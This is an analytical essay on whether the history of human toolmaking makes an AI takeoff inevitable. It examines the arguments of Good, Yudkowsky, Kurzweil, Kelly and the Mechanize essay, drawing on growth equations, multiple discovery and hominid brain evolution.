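# Does human technological evolution make an AI takeoff inevitable? The arguments and their weaknesses

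## The argument in steps, and what "takeoff" and "inevitable" mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether over days or decades. Some writers hold that the history of human technology makes a takeoff inevitable. They argue that humans outcompeted other animals by making tools and improving the ones they inherited, and that this process will eventually produce a machine that can do the improving itself. That machine would help build a better one, which would help build one better still, and machine ability would soon far exceed human ability.

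The argument contains four separate claims:

1. Humans succeeded by making tools and building on one another's inventions.
2. This process will produce machines that can themselves invent.
3. Such machines will speed up the making of better machines.
4. The speed-up will be large and quick.

The claim about tools rests on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until they exceed what any one person could invent alone. Nobody starting from nothing would work out the mining, smelting, forging and tempering needed to make a steel knife in one lifetime, yet a smith can learn the whole sequence from other smiths in a few years. In *Tool use and intelligence*, a published conversation, the researchers Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor disagree about how much of human success to credit to this inheritance. Baumann points out that a human without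 technology has no more command of the Earth than a lion has, and that the weapons that give humans the advantage took thousands of years of cultural evolution. Gloor answers that a lion could not use the weapons anyway, and that a society determined to educate chimpanzees would not get far. Both may be right, since inherited inventions are useless without minds able to draw on them. Cumulative culture can also be slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) notes that early in the history of the species, tens of thousands of years would pass without much accumulation.

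### How one claim can hold while the next fails

People could go on improving their tools forever without making a machine that invents, because such a machine might cost too much. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good recalls the British scientist B. V. Bowden saying on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. If that stayed true, engineers would keep producing better ships, looms and calculators, but people would still do the inventing.

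Machines might also invent things without improving the design of machines. For example, a system might discover new medicines year after year but contribute nothing to chips or learning algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a bleaker case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle" and does not predict. In this case, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves much less than he did because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

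The same scenario shows how machines could speed up their own improvement, but only slightly. Suppose an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets a return of log(*w*). It adds this return to its effort and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), then adds that, and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. The feedback raises the return by about a tenth of one per cent and then levels off.

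According to Yudkowsky, whether AI self-improvement fizzles or explodes depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from applying its latest improvement to the next one. He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor caused fissions that released, on average, *k* new neutrons. A chain reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because *k* exceeded one only with the help of a small share of neutrons that emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had been enough for a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

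The arithmetic of the uranium example also applies to AI, although uranium is not evidence about AI and Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. The speed of a self-feeding process depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes. A round takes years if AI systems can improve only when someone builds a new chip factory, but it could take far less time if they can improve by rewriting their own software.

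### What Good asserted and what he assumed

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers traces the basic argument for an explosion of machine intelligence to Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design one better than itself. This would "unquestionably" lead to what he called an intelligence explosion. In this kind of takeoff, AI systems design better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next.

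So Good asserts the last two claims outright: machines will improve machines, and the result will leave human intelligence far behind. He has a good case for the first, since a machine that outdoes people at everything also outdoes them at designing machines. But his definition doesn't settle how much better each successor will be. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale, the next one 5 points better, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 20 points better than the first. To get an explosion, Good needs a further premise, which he did not state. Chalmers later named it the proportionality thesis: an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky treats it as the main open question in the subject, and notes that many people have since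 questioned Good's "unquestionable" conclusion.

In his famous passage, Good starts from a definition and works out what would follow, assuming that an inventing machine will arrive. Elsewhere in the paper he supports this assumption with opinion. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. He also needed a step from a machine of ordinary human ability, which he agreed would be uneconomical, to one far above it. He wrote that it seemed "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence, but he gave no derivation, and the step depends heavily on that guess.

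Good's 1965 argument does not use the claim about human toolmaking. He came closest to it in an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), where he observed that for over 2,000 years men had devised tools that aid thought or partly replace it, from Aristotle's logic to the calculating machines of Pascal and Leibniz. He offered this as history, and his reason for taking intelligent machines seriously was that electronics handles information quickly and reliably. The evolutionary argument therefore adds a premise about how humans got here to Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, and evidence for that premise would not fill a gap in his reasoning.

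### Three questions inside "takeoff"

People who argue about takeoff often mean different things by the word. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects competing definitions because its author kept getting unexpected answers when he asked people what they meant by "slow" or "fast". Some writers use "slow takeoff" to mean one without sudden jumps, and others to mean one that lasts centuries. It helps to ask separately whether a takeoff happens, how fast it goes, and whether it includes a discontinuity, which is a jump well above the earlier trend.

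For speed there is a simple measure. As *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains, Bostrom sorts takeoffs into slow, medium and fast by the time that passes between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. This interval alone gives no information about the path between the two points. Take two invented histories of AI capability, on a scale where 1 is human level and 16 is far beyond it:

| Year | Smooth history | History with a jump |
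|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

Both takeoffs last four years, so by Bostrom's measure they are equally fast. In the smooth history, capability doubles every year, and anyone who plots the first two years can predict the rest. In the other, it grows by a quarter each year except the third, when it rises about eightfold, an increase that would have taken more than nine years at the old rate. An observer at the end of year 2 could not have predicted that jump from the trend. Fast progress can therefore be continuous, and a discontinuity can be small. If a program gained five years' worth of chess skill overnight, that would be a discontinuity in computer chess but probably not in any other field.

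In 1959, Good treated speed and discontinuity as one idea. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so he expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Yet he also argued for work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt, which implies that he did not think its speed was fixed in advance.

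More recent statements mix the questions in other ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, this is twenty times the normal pace, and progress could speed up smoothly to reach it. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as ending in a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", meaning a point after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. Such a break could follow a smooth rise in capability as easily as a sudden one.

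### Three meanings of "inevitable"

*The singularity overview and framework (2012)* separates the thesis of inevitability from the theses that an explosion would occur and that the resulting machines would be unfriendly. This is useful because "inevitable" has at least three meanings in this debate, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

"Inevitable" can mean that a takeoff will happen whatever anyone does. Proving this would require showing that no law, treaty, boycott or shortage of money could prevent it, so one workable way of refusing would be enough to refute it. Good's own writing does not support so strong a reading, because he was urging a project on people who might turn it down. He blamed the short-sightedness of the British Treasury for Charles Babbage's failure to complete his large calculating machine in the nineteenth century. Good opens his 1965 paper by saying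 that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and then worries that the money may not come.

"Inevitable" can also mean that a takeoff happens if development continues, which is how Chalmers argues. Prinz (2013) reports Chalmers's timetable as human-level AI within centuries, AI above human level within decades after that, and further advances that also take decades. The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and Prinz gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples. He therefore calls the outcome likely but not quite inevitable. Good's "unquestionably" is also conditional, since it applies only once the first ultraintelligent machine exists.

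In a looser sense, "inevitable" means very probable. The conditional claim does not establish even this without an estimate of how likely AI development is to continue. Suppose a takeoff is 95 per cent likely if development continues and impossible if it stops, and development has a 60 per cent chance of continuing. The overall probability of a takeoff is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 per cent. Calling takeoff inevitable because of the 95 per cent figure ignores the chance that development will stop, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to permit the research.

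### Four views of the argument

The view that technological history leads inevitably to machine intelligence depends most on the step from tools to machines that invent. The start-up Mechanize argues for that claim in an essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts all four claims. He thinks technological development is still accelerating and predicts a singularity before 2050.

Yudkowsky also accepts all four, but he takes human origins as a precedent for a sudden rise, because evolution did not need exponentially growing effort to get from early hominids to modern humans. He attributes that rise more to improved brains than to accumulated tools. Of the four views, his is the most favourable to a discontinuity.

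Others agree that humans rose through cumulative culture, that machines will invent things, and that these machines will help to make better ones. But they expect progress to be gradual because it will come from many minds and tools. Baumann thinks machines are more likely to overtake people in one domain after another than in all of them at once. Yudkowsky attributes a related position to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. In this view, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. That would still be enormous growth, so the disagreement with Yudkowsky is mainly about whether it comes as a jump and whether a single system could get ahead of everyone else.

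The remaining view is that the speed and continuity of AI progress are unsettled. People who hold it can accept the account of human toolmaking and expect machines that invent, while withholding judgement on how much those machines will accelerate their own improvement. They consider measurements of AI systems doing AI research more direct evidence on the question than anything in the human past.

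## The view that technological history leads inevitably to machine intelligence

Writers who think that the history of technology leads inevitably to machine intelligence base their case on the pace and order of invention. Technological progress seems to have sped up for as long as anyone can trace it, and some writers expect it to keep speeding up until machines far exceed people. People in different societies have also often made the same inventions in a similar order, which suggests that no single inventor or government decides what comes next.

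### The law of accelerating returns

The best-known argument from the pace of technological change is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage's products help to build the next. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use that technology to create better technology. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers designed new ones on workstations that worked out many of the details.

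Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, fits this idea into a history of the universe with six epochs, which differ in where they store information:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. Carbon allows especially complicated structures because it can bond in four directions.
2. **Biology.** Molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of what evolution has tried.
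3. **Brains.** DNA builds animals whose nervous systems store and process information. Humans eventually form abstract models of the world and plan changes to it.
4. **Technology.** Humans, who have both abstract thought and an opposable thumb, make simple tools and later machines that can store and evaluate information themselves.
5. **The merger of technology and human intelligence.** The Singularity begins here, as people combine the knowledge in their brains with the speed and capacity of their machines.
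6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

The first four epochs are history and the last two are forecasts. Kurzweil links all six through what he calls indirection, in which each epoch uses the previous epoch's information-processing methods to create the next.

Ray Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web to show that evolution and technology have accelerated. Life took two billion years to produce cells, whereas only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. With both axes logarithmic, the milestones fall close to a straight line, and he finds the same trend when he combines fifteen different lists of key events. Critics dispute how much of the line comes from the choice of milestones. Kurzweil also estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade.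 If so, each century brings 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the progress of the previous one.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies do not grow like this forever. Each one follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method reaches its limits. He argues that the overall trend continues because a new method takes over. For example, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios and were ready to replace the tubes.

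He thinks the trend survives outside shocks too. He describes the Great Depression as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy returned to where it would have been anyway. His argument is about inevitability because he thinks wars, slumps and exhausted methods might change the details of how machine intelligence develops but would hardly change the date it arrives.

### The growth equations

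*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, turns the law into a model. In this model, *V* is the computing speed that a given sum of money buys, *W* is the world's knowledge about designing and building computers, and *t* is time. Kurzweil starts with two assumptions:

- Computing speed is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *c*₁*W*.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed: d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

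Together they give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to its size, like money at compound interest. The solution is *W* = *W*₀ exp(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

By his own figures, however, the doubling time did change. Computing power per dollar took three years to double early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of it and about one year by the time he was writing. He therefore adds the resources that society devotes to computing, *N*, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well: *N* = *c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, so that

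d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*) *W*

and the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) exp(*c*₄*t*)].

With one exponential inside another, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose knowledge starts growing at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and resources double every ten years. The growth rate reaches 20 per cent after ten years and 40 per cent after twenty, and the doubling time of knowledge falls from 6.9 years to 1.7. Over the twenty years knowledge grows about 76-fold, compared with 7.4-fold at a steady 10 per cent.

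Kurzweil assumes exponential growth in resources rather than deriving it from his model. His reason is that cheaper computing attracts more money. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. But no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever, so the assumption can hold in the long run only if the whole economy comes to grow as fast.

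Other assumptions would give still faster growth. If d*W*/d*t* = *W*² and *W* starts at 1, then *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1. This is a mathematical singularity, but not the kind Kurzweil predicts. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, so he prefers the slower-growing rule d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*, which also produces a double exponential. The extra term represents a network effect, since he estimates that the value of a network with *n* members is proportional to *n* log *n*.

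Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a period of growth so steep that it looks vertical to people who have not merged with their machines. He expects growth rates to stay finite, so he is predicting a fast takeoff without a mathematical discontinuity.

The result depends heavily on which rule is right. In the table below, knowledge always starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

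| Growth rate of knowledge | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 1.10 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| √*W* | 1.10 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 6.25 |
| *W* | 1.11 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.1 |
| *W* + *W* ln *W* | 1.11 | 5.57 | 595 | 194 million |
| *W*² | 1.11 | infinite | – | – |

At *t* = 0.1 all five values are within about 1 per cent of one another, so an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell which rule produced them. By *t* = 3 one value has already become infinite, and the others range from 4 at the lowest to 194 million at the highest.

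### The assumption that carries the conclusion

Kurzweil's conclusion depends most on the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed. If that is true, doubling computing power doubles the pace of discovery, no matter how much people have already discovered. But if the easy discoveries come first, the returns to research should fall, meaning that the same increase in research effort would improve a technology less than it did before.

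In the row for √*W*, where returns diminish moderately, doubling the computing power raises the pace of discovery by only 41 per cent, and knowledge grows more slowly than an exponential. If exponentially growing resources are added, knowledge grows exponentially in the long run, but its growth rate no longer keeps rising. Diminishing returns of this size would therefore remove the double exponential from the model.

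Kurzweil thinks his assumptions are conservative. In the appendix he points out that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit design, a better way of wiring chips and a faster algorithm each increase computing speed by some multiple, so speed should rise more than in proportion to knowledge.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried out this idea in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to knowledge (*W*) multiplies computing power (*V*), so that *V* = exp(*W*). If a constant number of people do all the research, unassisted and at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially, as it does under Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, both quantities become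 infinite at a finite date.

This result weakens the inference from past trends. Computing power could have grown exponentially for decades without computers contributing to the research, so the trend alone does not prove that the feedback in Kurzweil's equations exists. Moravec also thought that *V* = exp(*W*) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation. The model still reached infinity when he weakened the assumption to *V* = *W*², but it gave only exponential growth with *V* = *W*.

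Even if the equations are right, they describe knowledge about building computers, and a fast computer is not necessarily an intelligent one. Kurzweil expects the software to come largely from studying the human brain, because brain scanning is also improving exponentially. He estimates that simulating the functions of a brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy by around 2023, and that the same sum would buy the capacity of ten billion brains by around 2049. Simulating every connection between neurons would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more, but this would delay his timetable by only ten years if computing power doubles every year. The timetable would therefore still roughly hold if he had greatly underestimated the brain's capacity, but it depends on researchers working out how the brain works.

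### Two recent versions of the argument

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both his law of accelerating returns and his timetable. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, reports that Kurzweil expects artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses people in every intellectual domain, by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. Kurzweil calls the arrival of general intelligence inevitable. In the book, he stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite.

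If the Singularity marks the point at which AI is far beyond human ability, his dates imply a takeoff of about sixteen years, which is slow compared with scenarios that take days or weeks. Sarosiek doubts that the dates follow from evidence and describes them as an expression of conviction. She also objects that his appeal to Moore's law neglects the limits that physics and energy supplies could place on growth.

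*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, July 2025) keeps the link with evolution but makes the conclusion conditional. It describes a technological singularity as a continuation of the rise in complexity that began with life and has been especially visible in technology since the Industrial Revolution. Biological evolution reuses working parts to build more complex organisms, and technology likewise recombines old inventions into new ones. If an AI system could do this with its own knowledge, it would improve in a cycle. A more accurate model of the world would let it act more effectively and gather knowledge that improved the model further. It might also build tools, as humans do.

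Erden argues that the machine learning of 2025 could not sustain such a cycle. When a neural network trains on a new task, it tends to overwrite what it learned on earlier ones. Its internal structure is so tangled that neither engineers nor the network can easily take out a useful part and reuse it. Erden proposes a new kind of design, based on research into how organisms develop, that would protect the parts that already work and build new ones on top of them.

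This claim differs from Kurzweil's in that the long acceleration continues into AI only if someone first solves a particular engineering problem. Erden also sets aside the question of how long the growth would last, and expects the degree of human control to be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability".

The weak point is the claim that AI must learn continually before it can help improve AI. Erden acknowledges that engineers can preserve a network's older skills by training it on old and new examples together, although this may become impractical for a system that has to handle millions of situations. Models that people retrain periodically could still speed up AI research.

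### Inventions that several people make independently

The argument from order begins with multiple discovery, in which different people independently make the same invention or discovery at about the same time. Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, collects many cases and concludes that the broad course of technology is fixed in advance. He starts with Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population growth. Kelly argues that another naturalist would have found the theory if both men had died young.

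The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery that only one person ever makes is an exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made the same discoveries.

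Kelly adds that most multiples leave no trace, because researchers usually turn to something else when a rival publishes first. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American academic scientists in 1974, 46 per cent believed that someone had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said it had happened three times or more. Merton's full thesis is still difficult to test, because its defenders can always say that a discovery made only once would have had a second discoverer if the first had not published.

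The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several catalogues of simultaneous invention into a set of 1,546 cases and counted how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, which is the pattern expected when many people each have a small chance of success. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are largely interchangeable.

A Poisson distribution, however, also allows for discoveries that nobody makes. Suppose that the possible discoveries of some period had an average of one discoverer each. About 37 per cent would have exactly one discoverer, 26 per cent two or more, and 37 per cent none. Under this model, a discovery will probably be made eventually if people keep looking for it, but its date is not fixed.

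More recent evidence suggests that some discoveries are much more likely to happen than others. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) analysed more than 40 million journal articles and looked for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations, a sign that they served the same purpose. The results support Merton's view that discoveries arise from their historical circumstances more than from individual genius. But a few findings had very many independent discoverers while most had few, a long-tailed distribution that does not fit the Poisson model. The average across science is therefore a poor guide to any one invention.

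### Separate teams and separate continents

Most people who independently made the same discovery read the same journals and worked in similar economies, so a shared culture could explain why their discoveries matched. Groups that had no contact with one another provide a better test, and Kelly cites two kinds of such groups.

During the Second World War, secrecy kept the teams working on nuclear energy apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. The teams shared the physics published before the war, so the case shows what happens once the prerequisites for a discovery exist. Four of the six teams largely ignored the formula as mere theory, and only one of the two that used it in experiments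 went on to build a bomb.

The other test comes from prehistory, when oceans separated continents. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and the region made up of east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions, where 1 means an identical sequence. When he included the Americas, the correlation was 0.85.

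Some of this agreement arises because some inventions depend on earlier ones, as an axe depends on knowing how to make blades. Other regularities, such as rock art always coming before sewing, have no obvious cause. But a correlation between sequences measures only order, and societies could make the same inventions in the same order thousands of years apart. Also, only 22 of the 53 inventions appeared in the Americas, even though Troeng had chosen inventions that had arisen in three other places.

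Kelly thinks that the more specific an idea becomes, the less inevitable it is. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, and they used different filaments, wires and voltages. He concludes that the general idea of an electric bulb was bound to appear, but the details depended on the inventor, the available materials, money and luck.

This distinction limits what the argument can show about AI. The general idea of a thinking machine may be inevitable in Kelly's sense, but how quickly such a machine could improve itself would depend on its specific design, the hardware it needed and who owned it, which are the kinds of detail Kelly leaves to circumstance.

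### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies this argument to AI most directly. It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and competition, rather than choice, mainly determine the course of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, which sells automation and aims to build AI agents that can do entire jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for work there. The belief that nobody can stop full automation suits the company's commercial interests, but that does not make the argument wrong.

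They compare technology to a tree in which each invention grows out of earlier ones. People could not have made telescopes before they learned to grind lenses. The authors say that we discover this tree and do not design it, because inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites do, often in several places at once. They give three main examples:

- **Aluminium.** In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt it. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passed an electric current through the mixture.
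- **The jet engine.** Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.
- **The telephone.** Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on 14 February 1876.

Accounts differ on whether Bell or Gray applied first to patent the telephone. Barnett and colleagues report that Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, whereas Kelly says that Gray applied three hours before Bell. The order doesn't affect the argument, since someone would have patented a telephone that year even if one of the two men had never lived.

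The essay's AI example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. The essay infers from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020. The invention therefore came about two years after its prerequisite.

This is a single case, and it assumes that computing power was the last missing prerequisite. People usually identify prerequisites by looking back from an invention that succeeded, which can make the rule true by definition. For example, Gregor Mendel put forward his theory of heredity in 1865, but biologists ignored it for 35 years, until three of them independently rediscovered it. Kelly attributes the delay to the theory not answering the problems biologists had at the time. But if a receptive audience counts as a prerequisite, an invention can never be late, and the rule cannot predict when the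 next one will arrive.

Barnett and colleagues support their argument about isolated societies with the example of Hernán Cortés's arrival in Mexico in 1519. The Aztec and Spanish civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farmland, cities laid out on grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and the concept of zero. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but share a lens, an iris and a retina. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. However, their list contains only similarities, and without a count of what each society had that the other lacked, a reader cannot judge how strongly the two converged.

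The argument for AI in particular depends on competition. Proponents give the example of cleaning rooms. A human cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in each room, whereas a factory could build a thousand autonomous robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Proponents think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so systems that replace workers will outcompete systems that assist them, and any country that declines to use the replacements will fall behind. They also think bans can delay a technology this valuable but cannot prevent it. That claim depends on how well past bans have worked.

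Multiple discovery supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. Hall and Héroult worked independently, so the world needed only one of them to get their process for making aluminium. But their case does not show what would have happened if both countries had decided not to make aluminium. Evidence that individual inventors are replaceable does not establish that a whole society has no choice, so the conclusion also depends on the separate argument about competition.

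### How far each argument reaches

Of the arguments here, only Kurzweil's tries to establish all four claims needed for an inevitable takeoff, from human toolmaking to a large and rapid speed-up. His case for the speed-up depends on an assumption about the returns to research. Erden also concludes that a rapid speed-up would occur, but only if engineers first adopt a new kind of AI design.

Kelly makes only the claim about human invention and does not forecast AI. Barnett and colleagues also predict machines that can invent, since inventing is one of the jobs they expect AI to take over. Their prediction of an unprecedented "age of invention" suggests that these machines would speed up technology, but they do not say how large the acceleration would be or how long it would take, or discuss how quickly AI systems would improve themselves.

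Full automation of work is different from a fast takeoff. If machines took over 2 per cent of today's jobs each year, automation would be complete in fifty years, and the machines might never be much more capable than the people they replaced. Conversely, AI systems might become far better than people at designing AI within a few years, while people still cleaned rooms because nobody had built a robot that could do it cheaply.

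## The view that human origins are a precedent for a sudden rise

Kurzweil's forecast depends on how much each round of research adds to the next, and the history of technology gives only indirect evidence about that. Yudkowsky looks for evidence in the evolution of the human brain instead. He considers graphs of computing power pointless for predicting AI because every better algorithm changes how much intelligence a given computer can produce.

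His argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection made hominids (humans and their extinct relatives, which biologists now usually call hominins) more intelligent without needing ever longer intervals for each gain.
2. Improving a mind therefore does not get steeply harder, at least up to the human level.
3. People built civilisation without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign the way their brains work.
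4. An AI could do the equivalent of all these things, so its abilities should grow much faster than human abilities have.

### Evidence that intelligence did not get steeply harder

Yudkowsky compares two stretches of the fossil record. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, whose brain was roughly the size of a great ape's, from *Homo erectus*. Another 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the later stretch would have lasted about 32 million years.

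This comparison assumes that both stretches produced similar gains in intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. Yudkowsky points to brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat (which affects speech), all of which he thinks changed at a steady or slightly increasing rate. He also argues that if intelligence had become much harder to improve, other species should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, might have developed a simple language while hominids were slowly adding grammar to theirs.

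However, humans had close rivals until recently. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and *Homo floresiensis*, a small-brained species that made sophisticated tools, lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago. These examples suggest that the leading species had close rivals for most of hominid history, though they don't show a separate lineage catching up, because both species shared much of their ancestry with modern humans.

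Time may also be a poor measure of how much selection took place. If selection for intelligence became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, an enormous amount of selection could have occurred in a short time, and each improvement might have been harder than the last. Yudkowsky replies with two results from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction *s* in a population of *N* individuals, it has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

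In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If successive improvements to the brain had brought much smaller reproductive benefits, brain evolution would almost have stopped.

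This calculation concerns reproductive benefits, which may not match gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if hominids strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage. The fossils would then make intelligence look easier to improve than it was.

He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking had little value, evolution would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by his estimate. He concludes that better brain algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting.

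A fourfold increase in brain size is also far short of a hundredfold one, which is evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it does not show how much intelligence a given increase in brain size produces. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that the benefits of further growth had levelled off by then.

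### What human inventors could not reinvest

Farming, science and computers greatly increased human power, but people could not use these gains to add neurons to their brains. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that human economic growth is a poor guide to the growth of an AI that can improve itself. Such an AI could use its gains at once to rewrite its software or run on more of the world's existing computers.

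He then considers a mind that improves itself. Natural selection pushed hominid intelligence upwards at a roughly steady rate, whereas a self-improving AI would push harder as it became more capable. He expects an AI to stall without outside help if it is too weak to find useful improvements, and to accelerate if it is more capable. He thinks few systems would stay between stalling and accelerating for long.

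Some limits on brains, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal, would not apply to machines. *Evolution of the human brain* also argues that a brain's processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size, and that a brain becomes less efficient beyond that. A computer does not have to fit inside a skull, although a large one still has to move signals between its parts.

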